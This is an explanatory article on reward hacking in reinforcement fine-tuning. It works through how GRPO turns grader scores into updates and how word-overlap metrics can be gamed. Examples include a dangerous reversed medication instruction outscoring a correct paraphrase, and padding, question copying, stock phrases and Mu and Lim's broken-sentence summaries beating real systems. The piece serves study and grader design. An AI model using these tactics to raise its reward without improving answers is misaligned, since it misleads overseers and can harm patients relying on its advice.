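# How trained models game text-similarity, partial-credit and weighted composite rewards

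## How a grader's score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write sensible answers. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program called a grader gives each answer a numerical reward, usually between 0 and 1, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, trains the model to reproduce a good answer supplied for each prompt. Reinforcement fine-tuning requires only a way to score whatever the model writes, so it suits tasks with many acceptable answers and tasks where checking an answer takes less work than writing one.

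A grader scores a model's samples because people cannot judge enough of them. For example, a hospital that wants a model to give correct medication advice cannot have a pharmacist read hundreds of thousands of samples, but the pharmacist can write one good answer sentence per question, and a program can measure how closely each sample resembles it. Training then increases the resemblance, which may or may not make the advice more correct. When the reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls, researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming. Models can game rewards based on similarity to a stored reference answer, partial credit for incomplete answers, or weighted sums of several scores. How much they can do so depends partly on how the training algorithm uses the score.

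### From a group of answers to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Asking the policy the same question eight times can therefore produce up to eight different answers, and the algorithm learns from the differences among their rewards. Amazon's cloud fine-tuning service uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to its manual, *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), largely to save memory and computation. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

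For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the answer that scored 0.9 more likely and the answer that scored 0.1 less likely. The two answers that scored 0.5 contribute nothing to the update.

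For each token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm divides the token's probability under the policy it is adjusting by its probability under the policy that sampled the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It changes the model's weights to raise the sum of these products. It stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. When the grader scores only finished answers, every token in an answer has the same advantage. The calculation doesn't separate the words that earned the score from the rest, so if an answer scores well despite a dangerous omission, training reinforces the omission too.

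With a decent reward, the loop does what its designers want. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a learned reward model meant to encourage correct final answers. The share of correct final answers rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

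Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same advantages as the group above, even though a reader might find the four answers equally good. The division also magnifies rare outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions nearly every sample gets right, or nearly every sample gets wrong, have a low standard deviation and so produce large advantages. If one answer in eight passes a pass/fail check, its advantage is +2.65; if four in eight pass, each gets +1. This helps on a hard problem, where the one success is worth learning from, but a rare answer that the grader overrates gets the same boost.

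A group of answers that all score the same contributes nothing to the training signal, because each answer's deviation from the group mean is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. A strict pass/fail grader produces many such groups on a hard task, which is the main practical reason for giving partial credit.

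### The charge for drifting

Most descriptions of the method include a brake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, write the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π_θ the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

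Suppose that after training, the policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and the starting model gave that answer with a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9, so at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.28. Training still favors the change if it raises the average reward by more than that. For an answer with a starting probability of one in a million, the penalty is 0.55. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss token by token instead of subtracting it from the reward, so these figures do not apply to it exactly, but the same reasoning does. The penalty discourages answers the starting model rarely gave, but it does little to prevent bad answers that model already wrote fairly often, and it penalizes good changes at the same rate as bad ones.

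GRPO training does not always include a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it, while the search-agent study keeps it. Even in *DeepSeekMath*, the iterative version of the algorithm resets the frozen copy to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty measures only drift within that round.

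### The graders that customers write

A hosted service runs this loop on its own machines, and the customer supplies the prompts and the grader. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, sets out several types. A `string_check` grader returns 1 or 0 according to whether the output equals or contains a given string. A `score_model` grader asks another language model for a number. The `text_similarity` grader compares the output with a reference answer under a metric of the customer's choice:

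- `fuzzy_match`, based on the character edits that separate two strings;
- `bleu`, `gleu`, `meteor`, `rouge_1` to `rouge_5` and `rouge_l`, which in various ways measure shared words or word sequences;
- `cosine`, which compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate encoder model assigns to the two texts.

OpenAI marks `cosine` as "Only available for evals", meaning tests of a model's output, and gives no reason. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the manual for a similar service on its Foundry platform, lists the same training metrics, also without `cosine`. Microsoft also includes `cosine` among its graders for evaluation.

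Customers who want something else can write a Python grader, a function that takes the model's output and the stored data for that prompt and returns a number. OpenAI's sample code uses a fuzzy match, and its test case compares "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair", which are worded similarly but mean different things. The function has no network access, so it cannot call an embedding service, and its code must stay under 256 kilobytes, which is too small to hold a useful neural encoder. The Python grader is therefore not a practical way around the restriction on `cosine`. Microsoft has an endpoint grader, in private preview, that sends each answer to a program on the customer's own server, where an encoder could run.

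Combined graders, which OpenAI calls multigraders, merge several scores using a formula in a field named `calculate_output`. In OpenAI's example, the model has to extract a name and an email address. A fuzzy match scores the name and an exact check scores the email, because OpenAI reasons that a misspelt name deserves some tolerance but the email has to be exactly right. The formula is `(name + email) / 2`, so a perfect name with a wrong email earns 0.5, the same as a correct email with a name that bears no resemblance to the right one. The field also accepts multiplication, powers, `min` and `max`, so a customer can instead write `name * email`, which returns zero whenever the email is wrong. Microsoft's example also averages two scores, a BLEU score for a summary and an exact check on a label.

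Customers of Amazon's service either write the whole reward as code, which runs on AWS Lambda (Amazon's system for running small programs on demand), or have a language model act as judge. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* provides templates for mathematical answers and for format checks. The code can report any number of metrics, but it returns a single `aggregate_reward_score` for each answer, and the customer decides how to compute that score.

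OpenAI's guide recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, so that the optimiser can detect which changes matter. In GRPO, gradual scores help keep the answers in a group from all receiving the same score. The guide also warns against graders that a model can exploit, and AWS asks for scores that are "normalized and non-exploitable". Neither explains how to tell whether a score is exploitable, which requires a definition of the term.

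### What counts as gaming

Three strings make the problem concrete:

- Reference: "do not give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease"
- Output A: "give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease"
- Output B: "people whose kidneys are damaged should avoid ibuprofen"

Output A drops "do not" and so recommends what the reference forbids. Output B gives the right advice in different words. Suppose a crude grader returns the share of an output's words that also occur in the reference. All seven words of A do, so A scores 1. Only "ibuprofen" does among the eight words of B, since "kidneys" does not match "kidney", so B scores 0.125. In a group with one A and three Bs, the advantage of A is +1.73 and that of each B is −0.58, so the update makes the dangerous answer more likely.

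Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of conflict into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns from the grader and J₂(π) for its average value under the true goal. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

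A grader and a true goal are a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose π always writes Output B and π′ always writes Output A. Word overlap ranks π′ higher, but π gives more correct medical advice, so word overlap and correct medical advice are a hackable pair. Gaming occurs when training moves a policy from π towards π′. People commonly also call it gaming when the reward rises but the true value stays the same.

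Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A reward that covers only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Leaving details out does no harm as long as everything left out together matters no more than any single item left in. Word overlap fails that test badly with the ibuprofen strings, because "do not" is only two of the nine words, yet dropping it reverses the instruction.

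The result is stricter for policies that choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a reward can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two functions is constant. Language models choose their tokens at random, so if the proof applies to them, every useful but imperfect grader is hackable. But the proof assumes a finite environment and a set of policies with no gaps, while a real network can represent only some policies and visits even fewer in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a pair of policies can make a reward hackable even if training would never reach the worse one. They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and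 optimising them led to hacking in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures reward hacking against a base policy, which for fine-tuning would naturally be the starting model. Under its definition, the reward must correlate with the true goal on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimisation leaves the true value below the base policy's level. This is closer to the customer's question of whether the fine-tuned model is worse than the one they began with. But the definition does not count a model as hacking if it improves for a thousand steps and then loses half the gain while its reward keeps climbing. The definition of Skalse and colleagues does cover this case, because the reward and the true goal rank the last two checkpoints in opposite orders. Comparing how they rank pairs is therefore more useful for choosing a checkpoint.

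That example also shows why honest improvement and gaming are hard to tell apart from the reward curve alone. Skalse and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which the true value first rises with the reward, then drops while the reward keeps rising. The early gains are honest improvement, with better answers earning higher scores, but the reward curve doesn't show when that improvement ends.

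An overfitted model has learnt peculiarities of its training prompts and does worse on new ones, so AWS tells customers to watch for training rewards that increase while validation rewards decrease. Gaming the grader may not produce that pattern. If a model has learnt that echoing the expected phrasing scores well, the trick works just as well on validation prompts, because the same grader scores both sets. Microsoft advises that the model might be reward hacking if the reward metrics diverge significantly. A gap between training and validation reward is a fair sign of overfitting, but both rewards can rise together even when the grader is wrong. OpenAI suggests a better check for model graders, which is to compare their scores with the judgement of human experts. A policy that has hacked its grader gets high scores from the grader and low ones from the experts.

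Finally, a grader can be noisy, meaning that its scores vary at random. Suppose a model acting as judge gives the same answer 0.6 on one reading and 0.8 on the next. Some groups will then favour the wrong answer, but over many groups the errors don't favour any type of answer, so they mainly slow learning. Scoring the same output repeatedly reveals this noise. The word-overlap grader above has no noise. It gives Output A a score of 1 every time, so a policy can learn to rely on that error.

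### Where the services stand in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job from starting one, and on 2 July it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027 and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner. In May, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* described o4-mini as the only model available for reinforcement learning on the platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026, and by mid-November it no longer listed the model among upcoming shutdowns.

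OpenAI is also retiring the graders. Its evaluation platform, the only place it offered the `cosine` metric, is scheduled to shut down on 30 November 2026. All nine models that OpenAI lists as possible judges are scheduled to shut down by 14 January 2027.

Microsoft Foundry offers reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and, by invitation only, for GPT-5, which Microsoft moved from preview to this restricted general release in May 2026. According to the schedule Microsoft published in June, o4-mini retired as a base model on 16 October 2026, which ended training for new customers. Customers who already fine-tune it can continue training it until at least 16 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 16 October 2027. GPT-5 is scheduled to retire on 6 February 2027. The open-weight models in Foundry's catalogue, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, support only supervised fine-tuning,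 according to Microsoft's table of models. Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as judges in April.

Amazon, by contrast, extended reinforcement fine-tuning in February to two open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). As of April, the list of supported models included both, along with Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite. A team that moves from OpenAI to Amazon has to supply its own similarity code. It can use the open-source packages rapidfuzz, nltk and rouge-score, which also come installed in OpenAI's Python grader.

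## Word-overlap scores and the outputs that maximise them

Researchers devised most of the word-overlap metrics on OpenAI's list to compare translation or summarisation systems. They ran each system over hundreds or thousands of texts, measured how many words its outputs shared with human-written references, and reported one number per system. In reinforcement fine-tuning, by contrast, every update pushes the policy towards whatever the formula counts, so it matters which words raise each score, which leave it unchanged, and what the easiest high-scoring answer looks like.

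### The formulas

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "patients with kidney disease" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output.

BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, relies on precision. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, give its formula, which for one output and one reference reduces to

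$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{out}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{out}}(g)}$$

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

where g runs over the n-grams of the output, c is the output's length in words and r the reference's. The minimum in the numerator is a device called clipping. Without it, an output consisting of "ibuprofen" nine times would have a 1-gram precision of 1 against the ibuprofen reference; with it, the precision is 1/9. BP is the brevity penalty, a rough substitute for recall.

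BLEU's designers meant the sums to run over a whole test set. The geometric mean is a problem on a single sentence because one p_n of zero makes the whole score zero. Many implementations avoid this by adding a small amount to the counts. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether its `bleu` grader does this. The calculations below use unadjusted counts.

Google engineers made GLEU as a training reward for single sentences. It pools all the 1- to 4-grams and takes the smaller of precision and recall. With m matches, T_out n-grams in the output and T_ref in the reference,

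$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{T_{\text{out}}},\ \frac{m}{T_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{m}{\max(T_{\text{out}},\ T_{\text{ref}})}$$

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, began as a recall measure. Researchers now often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, define both common variants that way:

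$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{2\, m_n}{N_{\text{out}} + N_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}}{c + r}$$

Here m_n is the clipped number of matching n-grams, and N_out and N_ref are the numbers of n-grams in the output and the reference. LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. OpenAI's guide does not specify whether its ROUGE graders return recall, precision or F1, and the choice greatly affects which poor outputs a policy can score well with.

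Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, wanted a metric that worked better than BLEU on single sentences. METEOR pairs up words in stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from the WordNet database. From the precision P and recall R of these pairs it computes

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P} = \frac{10m}{c + 9r}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

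Substituting P = m/c and R = m/r, where m is the number of paired words, gives the second form of F_mean. In this form, a word of the reference weighs nine times as much as a word of the output, so recall dominates heavily. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The score barely drops if the paired words form one long run, but it halves if they are completely out of order.

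### The ibuprofen answers, scored

The reference is again "do not give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease". The first two rows of the table are Outputs A and B from the previous section, and the other five are new. The ROUGE scores are F1 without stemming. The METEOR scores here count every word, although Banerjee and Lavie skipped some function words when matching identical words in their tests.

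| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | GLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.794 |
| B: people whose kidneys are damaged should avoid ibuprofen | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.112 |
| C: never give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.785 |
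| D: patients with kidney disease | 0.615 | 0.545 | 0.615 | 0.287 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| E: can patients with kidney disease take ibuprofen | 0.625 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.327 | 0.367 | 0.550 |
| F: do not give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease | 0.720 | 0.696 | 0.720 | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.927 |
| G: disease kidney with patients to ibuprofen give not do | 1.000 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

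Output A has seven words, all of which match, and the reference has nine, so ROUGE-1 is 14/16. The seven words are also in the right order, so ROUGE-L is the same. All four BLEU precisions are 1, so BLEU equals the brevity penalty, e^(1−9/7) = 0.751. A contains 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 22 n-grams and the reference contains 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30, so GLEU is 22/30.

Output B, the correct paraphrase, shares one word with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2/17. Stemming would match "kidneys" to "kidney" and double the score to 0.235, still far below A's. METEOR matches the two forms, but its chunk penalty removes half of the small gain because "kidneys" and "ibuprofen" come in the opposite order and aren't adjacent.

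The comparison of A with C is more troubling, because C only replaces "do not" with "never", which is about as close to the reference as a correct answer can be without repeating it. C still scores below A, which recommends the drug, on five of the six metrics, and ties with it on GLEU. The gap is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of two As and two Cs scored with ROUGE-L, each A has an advantage of +1 and each C an advantage of −1. Under BLEU, the unmatched word "never" lowers C's mean precision by 16% and relaxes its brevity penalty by 17%, which together leave C scoring slightly below A.

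Longer n-grams don't help here. "Do not" starts the reference, so dropping it leaves every later run of words intact, and ROUGE-5 still gives A 0.75. If the reference had been "patients with kidney disease should not take ibuprofen", dropping "not" would have broken several n-grams in the middle, and BLEU would have fallen to 0.61. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L would have risen to 0.93, because only one word in eight would be missing. The penalty for reversing an instruction therefore depends on where the negation is and how many words it takes, not on how dangerous the reversal is.

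A customer might respond by storing several correct phrasings and taking the highest score, which OpenAI's multigrader allows through its `max` function. This raises the scores of paraphrases that someone thought to write down, but it can also raise the scores of wrong answers. For example, adding C as a second reference raises A's ROUGE-1 score from 0.875 to 0.933.

### The cheapest way up

Much of what a policy can do to these scores follows from one small calculation. Suppose an output has c words, m of which match, and the policy is considering one more word that has a probability q of matching. Under ROUGE-1 F1 the expected score after adding it is 2(m + q)/(c + 1 + r), which exceeds the old score, 2m/(c + r), exactly when

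$$q > \frac{m}{c + r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding a word raises the expected F1 score when the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. For precision alone, that chance must exceed the current precision. For recall alone, any chance above zero is enough. For METEOR, ignoring the chunk penalty, the chance must exceed a tenth of F_mean.

A recall-only ROUGE-1 grader doesn't penalise extra words, so an output that lists the whole dictionary gets full marks as long as the reference's words are in it. F1 does penalise useless words, because each one enlarges the denominator, but it still rewards milder padding. At an F1 of 0.4, adding any word with more than a one-in-five chance of occurring in the reference raises the expected score. Common words such as "the" and "of" often meet that threshold, whether or not the sentence needs them.

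METEOR is much closer to pure recall. Output F contains the correct instruction followed by its opposite, using sixteen words for a nine-word reference, and scores 0.927 on METEOR, well above A. A policy that can't predict whether the reference is "give" or "do not give" can output both and lose about 7% of the available score. The same output scores a little over 0.5 on BLEU and GLEU because nearly half of its n-grams are surplus. Clipping contributes to these lower scores, since the repeated phrases would otherwise match twice.

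A reward based only on precision instead favours short, safe fragments. Output D, "patients with kidney disease", gives no advice, yet all four of its BLEU precisions are 1. The brevity penalty lowers its score to 0.287. This penalty is small near the reference length and large far below it. An output with 90% of the reference's words keeps 89% of its BLEU score, while an output with half of them keeps 37%. A policy therefore gains little by answering in four words, but it can gain by leaving out the last uncertain clause of a long answer, which may contain the dosage or an exception.

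GLEU penalises fragments by measuring recall directly and padding by measuring precision, since the score is the smaller of the two. But because the formula is m/max(T_out, T_ref), until the output has more n-grams than the reference, extra words don't lower the score, whatever they mean. "You must give ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease" adds two words to A and has the same GLEU score, 0.733.

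A policy can easily find words that are likely to match the reference by copying its input. Mu and Lim report that about three-quarters of the words in reference summaries of news articles also occur in the article. Copying a 400-word article that contained three-quarters of the words of a 66-word reference would earn a recall of 0.75 but an F1 of only about 0.21, so the policy must choose which parts to copy to get a high F1. In question answering, the policy can copy the question, and F1 penalises this only slightly because questions are short. Output E restates a question a patient might ask without answering it, and scores 0.625 on ROUGE-1, five times as much as B.

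Stock phrases can raise the score without using any information about the prompt. Suppose every reference in a medical dataset ends with "consult your doctor before taking any medicine". Against the lengthened ibuprofen reference, that sentence alone earns a ROUGE-1 of 14/23, or 0.61. Putting the correct advice of Output B in front of it lowers the score to 0.52, because B adds eight words and only one match. Once every sampled answer includes the phrase, GRPO's subtraction of the group mean removes its direct effect, but by then the phrase has already raised the reward curve for a reason unrelated to the quality of the medical advice.

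Word order is the remaining weakness. ROUGE-1 ignores it, so Output G, the reference written backwards, gets a perfect score. METEOR's chunk penalty removes half the score, which is its maximum, but the backwards sentence still scores more than four times as high as the correct paraphrase. ROUGE-L and the higher-order n-grams in BLEU penalise this case, but they do not prevent reordering in larger pieces.

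### Permutations with the same BLEU score

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked out how much reordering BLEU permits. In a machine translation, some pairs of neighbouring words also occur as neighbours in a reference and some do not. A cut between two words that do not form a matching pair destroys no matching n-gram, so the pieces between such cuts can change places without lowering any of the precisions. A translation of k words with b matching word pairs has k − b pieces, and

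$$(k - b)!$$

arrangements that score at least as well.

Callison-Burch and colleagues take their example from a 2005 evaluation run by the US standards institute, NIST. A system had produced a clumsy sentence that starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Counting punctuation, it has 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, so 8! = 40,320 arrangements keep those pairs together, including one that starts "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm". Some sentences from the system that BLEU ranked second in that evaluation had more than 10^73 such arrangements. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that words that matched nothing can also be changed without lowering the score, so "when" and "taken" could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters".

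The number of permutations shrinks as an output approaches its reference. Output A has seven words and six matching pairs, which leaves one piece and one arrangement. Scrambling is therefore most exploitable for poor answers early in training, and it doesn't explain why A is wrong. Fluent language models also rarely write scrambled sentences, and a policy can only be rewarded for answers it samples. Such models can more easily raise their scores through omissions, restated questions and stock phrases, since these are all ordinary English.

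Callison-Burch and colleagues also give two real translations of one sentence that have similar BLEU scores but very different human ratings. The reference translation was a report that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. One system's garbled translation mentioned the minister's statements and the conference but left out the boycott. The other correctly had the minister not attending. The garbled translation matched 27 single words and the correct one 24, and both matched 15 three-word sequences. Two judges gave the garbled translation 3 and 2 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the correct one 5 and 4.

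### Broken summaries that outscore good ones

Mu and Lim set out to build a system that produced plainly bad outputs without scoring badly. They used the CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles, each paired with a short human-written summary.

Their method follows from the ROUGE formula. They trained a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa to predict whether each word of an article would occur zero, one or two times in the reference summary. Training took one pass over 287,226 article–summary pairs and less than 14 hours on a single graphics processor that was already dated. A simple rule then assembled the output from the predicted words. It copied the longest stretch of the article made up entirely of predicted words, removed those words from the list and repeated until the longest remaining stretch had fewer than three words, or fewer than two in a variant.

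The procedure does not require its output to form sentences. For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the output includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." That output scored 56.8 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 47.3 on METEOR. A readable summary of the same article by SimCLS, the strongest summariser on ROUGE in the comparison, scored 55.5 and 40.0.

Over the 11,490 test articles the results were as follows.

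| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 |
| BART | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 |
| PNBERT | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 |
| Broken sentences | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 |
| Broken sentences, two-word variant | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 |

The first version of the attack only matches SimCLS on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, while the variant, which allows shorter fragments, beats it by 1.5 and 1.8 points. ROUGE-2 is harder to game with loose words because it counts only word pairs. On this metric, the variant does worse because shorter fragments break more pairs, and three of the six summarisers Mu and Lim tested beat both versions. But broken sentences still scored higher on ROUGE-2 than some serious systems. The outputs also began with a string of scrambled characters aimed at BERTScore, an embedding-based metric, and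 the string did not lower their ROUGE scores.

The classifier learned from reference summaries which words of an article they tend to keep. A policy trained against ROUGE gets the same information through its rewards, one score at a time, but this experiment did not train one. The experiment therefore shows that getting a high ROUGE score requires much less knowledge than writing a good summary. It does not show that training a fluent model against ROUGE would make it write broken sentences.

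As a defence, Mu and Lim suggest screening outputs for grammar before scoring them. They tried two measures on 100 articles. The first counts grammatical corrections, and it separated the attack, at 2.64, from the six real summarisers, at 1.59 to 2.17. The second compares the grammatical relations in an output with those in the reference. The attack scored better on it than two of the six summarisers, so it is a poor filter on its own. Mu and Lim expect attackers facing a grammar check to turn to fluent sentences that are factually wrong, like Output A.

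### Correlation with human judges

These metrics became standard because their scores correlated with human ratings. Banerjee and Lavie compared average scores with average human ratings for seven Chinese-to-English translation systems. The correlation was 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A metric that ranks systems this well may seem trustworthy as a reward.

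A grader scores single answers, so it loses the benefit of averaging over hundreds of sentences, which cancels most of a metric's errors. When Banerjee and Lavie correlated METEOR with human ratings sentence by sentence, they got 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic. Some of the drop from the averaged correlations reflects disagreement among the judges, and adjusting for their individual habits raised the figures to 0.365 and 0.403. The results look worse for summaries. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) found rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.18 between ROUGE and human ratings of readability and relevance, using three systems' summaries of 100 news articles.

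More specifically, GRPO needs a metric that correctly ranks answers to the same prompt. Banerjee and Lavie's sentence-level figures come from one system at a time over many different sentences, so part of the agreement with human judgments may arise because some sentences are easier to translate than others. That part of the agreement doesn't help when ranking eight answers to one question.

A metric's errors are systematic, and a correlation measured on ordinary outputs cannot show how the metric behaves on outputs chosen for their scores. In the 2005 NIST evaluation, seven systems translated Arabic into English. Six were statistical systems of the same kind. The seventh had English speakers who knew no Arabic choose among machine translations of phrases and edit the result. Human judges ranked it first, but it came sixth by BLEU score. Among the six similar systems, BLEU explained 87% of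 the variation in human ratings of adequacy (R² = 0.87). With the seventh included, it explained 14%.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then deliberately produced a second case. They trained a statistical system on one sixty-fourth of the available French–English text, an amount chosen to keep its BLEU score just above that of Systran, a rule-based translator. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and scored Systran's much higher.

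In both cases BLEU underrated good text, as it does with Output B, while Mu and Lim show the opposite error, overrating bad text. In all of these cases the way the text is produced changes, as it also does during training. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) connects this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and notes that earlier models trained on overlap metrics learned to write disfluent text with high scores.

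In the same NIST data, however, BLEU still tracked human judgement among the six statistical systems, even though most of them had already used BLEU to set their internal weights. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore consider such tuning an appropriate use of BLEU until something better is available. But this tuning only adjusts how much weight a translation system gives to a fixed set of features. Reinforcement fine-tuning can change the probability of every word the model writes, which gives it far more ways to raise the score without improving the translation.

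## What happened when translation and summarisation systems were trained on BLEU and ROUGE

In 2015, neural networks that wrote translations and summaries learned to do so one word at a time. The network saw the reference text up to some point and adjusted its weights to make the next word of the reference more probable. Over a whole text, this means minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

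where w_t is the reference's word at position t. Researchers then judged the trained network by the BLEU or ROUGE score of its complete outputs. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, objected that training and use differed in two ways. A network in use continues from its own words, mistakes included, although in training it only ever continued from correct ones. They called this exposure bias. The loss also treats each word separately, while BLEU and ROUGE depend on the whole text.

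An earlier remedy for exposure bias let the network continue from its own words in training, but still trained it to predict the reference's word at each position. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the network to write "walk" again. Scoring the finished sentence avoids this problem.

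Ordinary training can't optimise BLEU or ROUGE directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no words and so doesn't change the score. Ranzato and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that works on the same principle as GRPO. REINFORCE failed when the network started with random weights, because a network picking at random from about 10,000 words almost never writes anything that scores. Their method, MIXER, began with next-word training. It then used the reward to train only the last two or three words of each output, and added earlier words in steps until the reward covered the whole text.

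On German–English subtitles of TED talks, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73, and on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. For a third task, writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, Ranzato and colleagues trained one model on each metric:

| Headline model | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, trained on ROUGE-2 | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, trained on BLEU | 15.1 | 9.32 |

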